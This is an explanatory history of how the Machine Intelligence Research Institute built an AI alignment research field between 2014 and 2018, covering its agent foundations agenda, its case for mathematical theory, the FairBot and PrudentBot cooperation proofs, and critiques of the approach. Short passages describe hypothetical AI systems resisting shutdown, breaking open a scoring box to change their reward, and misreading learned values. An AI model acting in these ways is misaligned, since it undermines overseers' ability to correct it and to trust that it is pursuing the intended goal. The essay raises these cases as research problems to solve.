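# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruited mathematicians for AI alignment, 2014–2018

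## MIRI and its turn to technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It focuses on AI alignment, the problem of building such systems so that they reliably pursue goals that are good for people. In the early 2010s very few researchers worked on the technical side of that problem. Between 2014 and 2018 MIRI and a few allied organisations tried to build a research field around it, looking mainly for recruits with strong mathematical and philosophical ability. They ran workshops, published study guides, paid for local groups and supported a summer camp for gifted school students. A small number of the people they reached went on to work for MIRI.

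### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first meant it to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but turned to safety when he came to see such systems as dangerous. He worked there alone until 2004. The institute then grew, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, according to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI, and Less Wrong, a web community devoted to better reasoning, whose core texts were Yudkowsky's long essay series, the Sequences. MIRI counted little published research from 2000 to 2012: a few non-technical works on "Friendly AI" (its early name for AI that is reliably good for people), some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers.

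In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit, and most of the proceeds went into a fund for a future Friendly AI team. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, announced a move into research in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that twelve years of movement-building had made the community large enough for the institute to hire qualified researchers, if donors funded them. The institute changed its name in January 2013, mainly to end the confusion with Singularity University, but also to help recruitment. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name.

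After three months of planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to do less public outreach and to shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It explained both changes in a strategy post that spring (MIRI 2013). MIRI doubted that more outreach would add much, and more prestigious groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to make the same case. It already had introductory papers for newcomers. Strategy research, such as forecasting how AI might develop, seemed valuable but hard to advance by spending money, because few people knew enough to do it and a few experts held much of the existing analysis without having written it down. MIRI believed it had an advantage over everyone else in Friendly AI theory, mainly because of Yudkowsky. It prioritised problems that mathematicians could already work on over those that were still philosophical.

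MIRI did not promise in the post to hire anyone. It preferred to run small workshops first because they were a cheaper way to learn who could do the work.

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees. Yudkowsky was the only researcher, and the other four, including Muehlhauser, ran the organisation. MIRI defended the ratio by arguing that good administrators are easier to find than Friendly AI researchers, so it made sense to employ enough of them to spare researchers from working on grant proposals, event logistics and bibliographies. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the newsletter's claim of a year earlier. Carl Shulman and Alex Altair, both MIRI researchers in the spring of 2013, were not among the five full-time staff in December.

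MIRI had laid some of the groundwork for hiring, however. The operations part of its *2013 in Review* (2013) records a larger office two and a half blocks from the University of California campus, which made visits and workshops easier to host. It also records an exemption from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the US work visas for skilled foreigners, so MIRI could recruit abroad.

### The allied organisations and *Superintelligence*

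MIRI could narrow its work because others took over what it dropped. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, took on training in reasoning. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to the EA Forum's community encyclopedia entry *Center for Applied Rationality*. It taught techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on one's goals. MIRI stayed close to CFAR and expected to benefit from the people CFAR trained.

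The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford did much of the strategic research and public outreach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a small multidisciplinary group to study large questions about humanity's future. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge did similar outreach. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched in May 2014 with an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In January 2015 it brought leading AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and later that year it opened what FLI's *Our history* calls the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. The groups' work overlapped. MIRI's review of 2014 noted that FHI had produced some technical results that year and that MIRI still gave talks and interviews.

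The most influential outreach came from Oxford. Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI was getting out of hand, as his colleague Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a study of how machines far more intelligent than people might arise and why they would be hard to control. *AI*, a University of Oxford case study, reports that the book sold more than 250,000 copies and won endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. It adds that the head of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, named the book among the things that had convinced him that the risk mattered. The university wrote the case study to demonstrate the impact of its own research, so its larger claims about changed public opinion and policy should be treated with some caution. MIRI agreed that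 the book was important, however. It called *Superintelligence* the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve, and credited others with most of that year's surge in public attention.

As a result, MIRI could recruit without arguing from scratch that there was a problem, but it still had to explain what a researcher could do about it. By mid-2014, MIRI was hearing that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and which parts of it they and their students could take on.

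### The problems on offer

On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who had joined the staff in April. MIRI later renamed the paper, and the programme it describes became known as agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and trust its own reasoning reliably.

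*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) groups six problem areas under three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its designers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein limited themselves to problems that people could work on before anyone had built a smarter-than-human system and that few others were studying. They considered program verification, the practice of proving that software meets its specification, crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.

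Four of the six areas make up what they called highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the programme.

Research on realistic world-models looks for a formal account of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's classical theory of induction places the learner outside the environment it predicts. Tying goals to the model is also difficult. For example, designers might want a machine to produce diamond, which they define by its atomic structure. If the machine models the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs some way to identify atoms in a model whose basic parts are not atoms.

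Decision theory studies which available action is best for an agent, given its preferences and a description of its surroundings. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move, so they either both cooperate or both defect. Ordinary causal reasoning still recommends defection, because it holds the copy's move fixed.

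Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will fall into. Standard probability theory cannot represent this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of any hypothesis.

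Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent more intelligent than the reasoner. A program that designs a smarter successor cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every situation; if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But even if the successor reasons the same way as the program, the program cannot prove that this reasoning is sound. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that could prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" for every statement could also prove every statement, including the false ones. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

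The remaining two areas deal with human error and human values. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist correction by its programmers. The small test case is a shutdown button. The task is to find preferences that make the agent shut down when someone presses the button but give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. A technique from Stuart Armstrong at FHI makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it only partly solves the problem.

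Nobody can write out in full what people want, so in value learning a system would have to learn it from examples. If the training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A powerful system following that rule might manufacture smiling animatronics. Soares and Fallenstein wanted methods that would let a system notice what its examples leave ambiguous and ask its operators about it.

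MIRI's page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists a supporting paper for each of the six areas, followed by an annotated bibliography. A newcomer could go from the overview to open problems in whichever area interested them.

### The mid-2014 plan and the funnel

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set three goals for the following six to twelve months: to produce more Friendly AI research, to recruit more Friendly AI researchers, and to raise money for both. An overview of the research agenda was first on its list of recruiting tactics. MIRI considered its new direction tested and ready to scale. Its evidence was that its workshops had, by its own assessment, made progress on many fronts without running out of problems, and that its allies had succeeded with outreach.

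When recruiting conflicted with building a wider field, MIRI chose recruiting. It reasoned that the research was best done as a full-time career and that only MIRI then offered such jobs. The claim about jobs was true only of full-time work on Friendly AI theory as Yudkowsky conceived it, which was the definition MIRI's own reviews mostly used. FHI had hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, according to Sandberg. Under MIRI's narrower definition, the field could grow no faster than MIRI's payroll, apart from people who worked on the problems in their spare time or alongside an academic post.

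MIRI also planned to keep its research workshops mainly for veterans and to teach beginners separately. It had found both of its new researchers through the 2013 workshops, but people who had not followed the work for long had struggled to contribute. These newcomers needed better tutorials and more time with the problems.

In its review of 2014, MIRI described its recruiting as a funnel with three stages: prospecting, prospect development and hiring. It placed its local groups, called MIRIx, in the first two stages. The table sorts the other activities from 2013 to 2018 by their main purpose, though several served more than one stage.

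| Stage | Aim | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | Find people who might be able and willing to do the research | Yudkowsky's essays and fiction; CFAR workshops; SPARC, a camp for mathematically talented school students; MIRIx groups; from 2018, AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops |
| Prospect development | Bring them to the point where they can contribute | Study guides; MIRIx groups; introductory workshops; the online research forum; from 2015, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program |
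| Hiring | See candidates at work on real problems and employ the best | Research workshops; research visits to Berkeley; paid part-time research |

Fiction was an important part of the first stage. Muehlhauser usually asked new donors and new people doing useful research how they had first come across MIRI or its circle. In the outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he reported, without giving counts, that the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments, followed by the Sequences. He thought direct appeals about superintelligence had attracted people interested in future technology, while the novel and the essays attracted people who wanted to reason better and were more likely to do something useful when they later heard the case for alignment research. Networking events where staff talked to strangers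 about superintelligence had produced almost nothing. MIRI therefore cut its direct appeals and gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the novel's opening chapters.

During 2014 MIRI put recruiting ahead of fundraising, and by early 2015 it had four technical researchers, up from one. Muehlhauser still thought the research programme had grown more slowly than he wanted. He attributed this mainly to a lack of staff to launch new recruiting efforts, and MIRI looked for more operations people.

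## Why MIRI thought alignment needed mathematicians

MIRI looked for mathematical ability because of a view about what kind of problem alignment is. It set out that view in pieces, in blog posts, in the research agenda of December 2014 and in answers to critics. The fullest version appeared in the summer of 2015, when MIRI published *MIRI's Approach*, a post by Nate Soares, its new executive director. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

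1. Engineers cannot build a solution to a vague question. Someone has to turn the question into mathematics first.
2. The questions that most need this treatment are the ones nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power.
3. Trial and error is too risky a substitute for understanding when a system is more intelligent than its designers.
4. The theory therefore has to come before the systems, and ordinary AI research may not produce it in time.
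5. So alignment depends on people who can formalise unclear problems and prove things about them, and very few such people work on it.

### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Luke Muehlhauser illustrated the first premise with the history of research on causality. For centuries, philosophers asked how anyone can learn what causes what. Some thought it was impossible, or possible only by experiment, while others clarified related concepts such as probability and correlation. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone can sometimes reveal causes. Suppose that rain and a lawn sprinkler are unrelated overall, but that on days when the grass is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on if it did not rain. That pattern fits a model in which rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass, but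 not a simple chain in which one affects the other through the grass. Engineers later wrote software that draws such inferences from a data set in seconds.

Muehlhauser described Friendly AI research as a path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, with each part of the work at some point along it. The problem of keeping an AI benevolent while it rewrote its own code was still mostly philosophy, though researchers had turned toy versions of two parts of it into mathematics. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. He gave Solomonoff induction as a cautionary example. MIRI, in its research agenda, found this theory of learning inadequate as a model of an agent inside its own world, but some very sophisticated thinkers had taken it for a complete answer to the problem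 of induction. Muehlhauser believed that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AI.

The causality story shows that a philosophical question can become an engineering one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields application has come before theory, but they argued that where mistakes can cost lives, certain theoretical insights need to come first.

### What unlimited computing power would not solve

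MIRI chose its problems by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler. Soares imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter and the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which he borrowed from the agenda. Nobody knows how to write a program that would pursue this goal, even with that much computing power.

Computer vision, by contrast, has a solution in principle, though no real machine could run it. The problem can be posed as an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could treat every possible program, up to some size, as a hypothesis about the box. It could discard the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, then give the answers that the rest predict will score well, with more weight on simpler hypotheses. Soares thought the same method would, roughly speaking,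 solve any reinforcement learning problem, meaning any task in which a system learns to earn a high score. The box has to be indestructible because the program's best plan might otherwise be to break it open and change the scoring.

The method fails for diamond because nothing outside the program supplies a score. The program has to model the world, predict what each plan would do, and measure how much diamond the predicted outcome contains. It can't do this with the brute-force hypotheses, because they output only predicted observations and no part of them is labelled as a carbon atom.

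Soares therefore divided open problems in AI into those that people could solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that nobody could solve even in principle. Most AI researchers worked on making known solutions practical, and he considered deep learning, the training of large neural networks, a powerful tool for doing so. MIRI worked on the second kind of problem. As in the agenda, it kept only problems that were ready to be worked on, that others neglected, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine. Soares thought few would object to these filters, but he expected disagreement over the opening question and over whether answers to it would help with real systems.

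Soares defended the question with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He was right, but he argued partly that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of all possible moves. That search is far too long to carry out, and a chess computer, Deep Blue, did not beat the world champion until 1997. But Soares argued that someone who understood no more than Poe would not have been ready to start writing a practical chess program.

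*Unbounded analysis*, an essay defending the same method, lists several ways the method goes wrong. Nobody can run the code, so errors survive longer. Researchers can also simplify away the thing that confused them, for example by assuming that a program can simulate its successor exactly, which removes the problem of trusting a smarter successor instead of solving it. Or they can hide the difficulty in a symbol that nobody knows how to calculate, such as the "ideal goodness" of a chess move. A paper that was very easy to write is a warning sign. Watching for these problems helps researchers do the theory well, but it gives little indication of whether future AI systems will resemble the theory.

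### Why testing would not be enough

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to design a circuit that produces a regular signal (an oscillator). One design left out the capacitors that human engineers would consider essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares concluded that powerful search processes find solutions their designers did not foresee. He also argued that Bird and Layzell would never have noticed the problem if they had tested the algorithm on a simulated board with only the features they considered relevant.

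Soares called testing essential but insufficient. He and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding, meaning an exact account of the problem a system is supposed to solve and of why that particular system solves it. Nobody could explain why a system worked before it existed, but researchers could already work on describing the problem. This is also why MIRI saw its main challenge as design, not as proving that some AI was safe. In a public question-and-answer session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) said that researchers first had to find out which properties an aligned system should have.

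Soares and Fallenstein worried that the theory might not develop by itself. They thought engineers might build a superintelligence using heuristics that nobody fully understood, and that nobody would probably be able to align it. They also expected the theory to be useful whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred. Soares argued that people are bad at predicting technology but have often worked out the theory of a subject decades early. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved useful once computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its foundations after others had spent centuries running into paradoxes.

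In mid-2015, MIRI had three people on its research team and far more open problems than they could tackle, so it could have used more researchers. It selected the team for proficiency in mathematics and computer science, not for skill in forecasting or politics. Whether the world needed more such researchers depends on the other four steps.

### A worked example: programs that cooperate

One MIRI result seemed to show the whole method working, at least as far as the mathematics. Muehlhauser cited it as a case in which a philosophical idea had mostly become mathematics. The result came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published the details in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version also appeared at a workshop of the 2014 AAAI conference,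 a major AI meeting.

The philosophical idea was Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality". Hofstadter argued that two players in the prisoner's dilemma who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same decision, much as a program and its exact copy would. They should therefore cooperate, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game theorist J. V. Howard compared the players to two good students who do the same sum and must get the same answer. Decision theorists dispute the argument because neither player's choice affects the other's.

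Researchers made the idea exact by replacing the human players with computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. In the 1980s Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out that two copies of such a program are in equilibrium, because neither side would gain by submitting a different program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, a stray comment in one program's code is enough to make the other defect. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

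#### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that reason about their opponents by looking for proofs. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs once the programs are encoded as numbers. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

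It is less obvious what FairBot does when it meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with that rule, and at first sight so would mutual defection. Löb's theorem decides the matter. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in PA". The theorem states:

*If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.*

If Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then PA can prove P. The standard derivation uses a self-referential sentence Q, built so that PA proves Q equivalent to "if Q has a proof, then P". Given a proof of Q, PA could also prove that this proof exists, and the two facts together give P. So PA can prove that if Q has a proof, P has one too. Now suppose PA also proves that if P has a proof, then P is true. Then PA proves that if Q has a proof, P is true. This is equivalent to Q, so PA has proved Q,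 and because Q has a proof, P follows.

To apply the theorem, take two FairBots, whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of FairBot, a proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. So □A → B and □B → A.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
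3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which makes this cooperation possible, also causes the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor. Vladimir Slepnev had found the FairBot result earlier and written it up in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues credited and built on.

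The table compares this game with one against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The payoffs are those in Howard's version of the dilemma.

| Step | FairBot against another FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| What FairBot tries to prove | The other FairBot cooperates with it | DefectBot cooperates with it |
| What the opponent's code implies | It cooperates if it can prove that FairBot does | It defects against everyone |
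| Whether a proof exists | Yes, by Löb's theorem | No, if PA is consistent, because PA proves the opposite |
| FairBot's move | Cooperate | Defect |
| Opponent's move | Cooperate | Defect |
| Payoff | 2 each | 1 each |

The outcome depends on how the programmer words the rule. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, sounds much like FairBot, but two such programs defect against each other. The proof uses the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

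#### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault, because FairBot could have defected and scored higher. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot passes the first check but fails the second, because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, and no sound system can prove that it defects. So PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

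FairBot passes both checks, but only because PrudentBot uses a stronger set of axioms for the second. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. Showing this requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PrudentBot therefore does the second check in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both checks, it could not even cooperate with itself.

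#### Judgement and proof

The researchers had to choose their starting assumptions themselves, because they could not derive them from mathematics. They decided that access to source code was a fair stand-in for the knowledge Hofstadter's players have that they think alike. They also decided that a good program must never be exploited and should take advantage of CooperateBot.

They defended that last choice with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it has not. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody would feel obliged to go out for the virus's sake. The researchers argued that many things in the world could be described as CooperateBots, and that people ignore the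 interests of most of them without qualms.

After they had made these choices, the remaining work was mathematical. Cooperation followed from Löb's theorem, and PA+1 made PrudentBot work. Barasz and colleagues then defined a general class of "modal agents", programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. Because these programs respond to behaviour rather than exact code, they can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. The researchers also proved that PrudentBot needs its second check, because a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Two of them wrote a computer program that checked the results.

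The proofs also raised the philosophical question of whether PrudentBot was the best possible program in any useful sense, and the researchers could not settle it. No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish it for an arbitrary feature of its code. They described one such opponent, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They thought nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no elegant way to express that mathematically.

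Muehlhauser's description of the result was somewhat generous. Hofstadter had thought it enough for the players to know that they were similar, but the theorem requires each to have a perfect copy of the other's code. Some of the original idea is therefore missing, as Muehlhauser said tends to happen when philosophy becomes mathematics. Barasz and colleagues were more careful. They asked whether their work implied that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet", because the exchange of code was artificial and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They had shown that a better decision theory was possible, but not that it was practical. The 2016 work on Löb's theorem extended the result to programs with limited resources.

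The example supports MIRI's belief that formalising a problem is a skill of its own. It is weaker evidence that the work needs exceptional mathematicians. Once someone has written down FairBot, the main proof is five lines long and relies on a theorem from 1955. PrudentBot and the theory of modal agents required more knowledge of logic, but much of the difficulty was in deciding what to prove.

### Early objections to idealised models

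When MIRI's 2015 post appeared on Less Wrong, several readers objected to its central question. Jacob Cannell compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and engineers judge a technique by trying it. Cannell thought that assuming unlimited computing power could make a problem harder, because a program with that much power would naturally try to predict the far future in full detail, and it would then be almost impossible to say which futures were good. Cannell pointed to human children as an alternative, since they start with a small model of the world and simple values and develop both together.

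Another reader thought the diamond puzzle might be a product of MIRI's assumptions. An ideal reasoner with infinite computing power can replace its whole picture of the world with a single, most detailed model, and then has to find the carbon atoms in it. A limited system would keep several models and switch between them as needed, and the task would be to make "carbon atom" refer to the same thing in each. The reader thought AI developers would need to solve this problem to build any generally capable system, and that machine learning experiments seemed the best way to solve it.

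Soares replied that he was not after exact solutions and was happy to accept an answer that relied heavily on statistics. He denied that a messy world requires messy methods. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could have defended their methods in the same way. Pearl and others then connected probability with graphs and replaced a class of improvised techniques. Soares believed that AI still lacked tools of that importance. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In speech recognition, computer vision and most other fields, hand-built systems had lasted for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

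Cannell and Soares also disagreed about testing. Cannell asked why researchers could not test for safety early, on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and breed from the safest as the systems grew more capable. Soares endorsed another reader's answer, that researchers would first need a way to show that safety properties found in a small system persist when that system gains more resources. Cannell accepted that a guarantee would be nice, but asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations either.

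### Dewey's critique

Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's early technical researchers, had moved to Open Philanthropy by 2017 and led its work on technical AI safety. That year he published a long assessment of highly reliable agent design. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no convincing account of what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide that account.

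Dewey could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that it inspired them, but he knew of no practical use for it. He reasoned that if such theories were going to help with advanced AI, the early ones should already help somewhat with current systems. He also gave weight to the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers, including reviewers Open Philanthropy had consulted. He saw about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place.

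He then lowered the figure to about 10% because he saw a more promising alternative. Developers could train a system on human examples and feedback so that it reasoned in ways people approved of. Dewey took much of this from Paul Christiano, who argued that such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human values. With even a vague understanding of people, it would know that they do not want to be killed. If it started out roughly right, it would ask its users what to do, avoid manipulating them and improve from there.

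Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test, because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl better examples of what he hoped for. He did not expect anyone to prove an advanced AI safe or to write one without bugs, and he thought that most serious flaws would simply stop the system from working. He worried more about early design choices that look minor but later prove very hard to undo. His example came from the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still causing security flaws decades later.

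Soares's examples show that theory can be very useful to AI, but they do not explain why MIRI's kind of theory had not yet helped with any existing system, which was Dewey's more specific question. Dewey still did not think a 10% chance was negligible. Few other people were likely to do this research, so he wanted it to continue, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for it.

Christiano had co-written the robust cooperation paper and had the skills MIRI wanted, but by 2017 he was working at OpenAI on a different approach. In the 2016 session, Soares traced their disagreement to how hard it would be to align a system without a principled understanding of its abstract reasoning. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to two posts on the question, one about the differences with Christiano and one by Jessica Taylor on the motives for MIRI's own research. The disagreement was still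 open five years later, when Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, described MIRI's approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

### The argument after deep learning

In the 2015 discussion, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how advanced AI builds its models of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm and walk him through an example. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer not to know either, because the system was just a big neural network after a long period of training. The second answer is much closer to what happened, since the leading AI systems are large neural networks and their developers understand only part of how they work.

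This counts against Soares's forecast, and against the idea that theory has to come before powerful AI. It is weaker evidence against the claim about safety, because Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 that people might build very capable systems without understanding them. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* restates that claim for the new situation. Developers have learned the "bitter lesson", an argument that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human insight, so they are likely to learn little about how AI works by taking the fastest route to making it more powerful. The essay considers the prospects for alignment quite dim without a science of artificial minds.

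But according to the essay, a science of AI would probably make systems more powerful well before it made them safe. Soares and Fallenstein had played down this difficulty in the original argument. They accepted that their theory might help with AI in general, but expected it to be especially useful for alignment.

MIRI's 2014 agenda was supposed to be worth pursuing whether advanced AI was near or far. But ten years later, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team because it no longer expected significant results soon enough.

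Some researchers still defend the original method, including Alex Altair, who worked at MIRI in 2013. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes a field that studies something in the real world, agents, but does so almost entirely by proving theorems, which sets it apart from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. Altair has never felt the need for an experiment. The powerful agents Altair studies do not exist, creating them for a test would be too dangerous, and current AI models do not yet behave in the way Altair wants to understand. The closest comparison is the theory of computation. Turing did not need experiments for his 1936 paper, and researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

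In a reply longer than the post, one reader argued that people remember the few mathematical ideas that proved useful and forget the great majority that didn't. The reader added that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, so success there is little evidence that a theory of agents will succeed. The reader also argued that researchers can test their ideas on humans, who are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and on current AI models, which are cheap to experiment with. The reader saw no reason to rely on a theory for the first dangerous AI if it explained nothing about humans or current models.

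A second reader defended Altair, arguing that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing's machines all began with philosophical or mathematical reasoning, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded only after scientists had tested and corrected them. The critic also objected to treating philosophy and mathematics as one activity, because philosophy helps people make sense of what they observe, while mathematics can make a theory look rigorous before anyone knows whether it describes the right thing.

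The robust cooperation result has held up better than the wider argument. It has become a standard example in the study of programs that can read each other's code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the FairBot proof in an appendix to show how such programs can reach stable cooperation. The result is a real contribution to game theory, though it is some distance from MIRI's goal of helping people design a safe superintelligence.

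Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory influenced MIRI's agenda, makes a more basic criticism in the discussion of *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on the alignment field. As Ngo understands it, Dai thinks that people in general, and MIRI in particular, are bad at philosophy and strategy. Ngo suspects that Dai overstates how far MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI itself. Muehlhauser had also called the step from philosophy to mathematics the weak one, but he took this as a reason to find people who could do it better. If Dai is right, such people are very hard to find, and a talent for proving theorems doesn't reliably identify them.

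## The kind of researcher MIRI looked for

MIRI looked for more than mathematical talent. According to its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the institute had until then known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Luke Muehlhauser had described this kind of person in some detail six years earlier, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute and hoped to host a team that might itself build a Friendly AI.

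### Muehlhauser's list of 2012

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a June 2012 Less Wrong post, Muehlhauser called the recruits he wanted "superhero mathematicians". He listed six main traits, gave a reason for each, and sketched a plan for producing people with all six.

| Trait | Reason given | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Very high intelligence and mathematical skill | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics | Find people who already have it |
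| Unusual rationality | It helps people avoid philosophical confusion and work well together | Teach it |
| Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | A hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire away someone with dangerous knowledge | Teach people about the risk and see who becomes committed |
| Altruism | The fate of humanity might be in the team's hands | Select for it among the committed |
| Trustworthiness | Most of the work would be on AI designs that less careful people could misuse | Select for it among the committed |
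| Hard work and determination | The problem is very difficult | Select for it among the committed |

Muehlhauser thought the number of people who already qualified might be very close to zero, especially because so few were committed to reducing AI risk. He considered mathematical ability harder to change than the other traits, so he wanted to start with people who had it and help them develop the others. The best candidates would then work a three-month trial.

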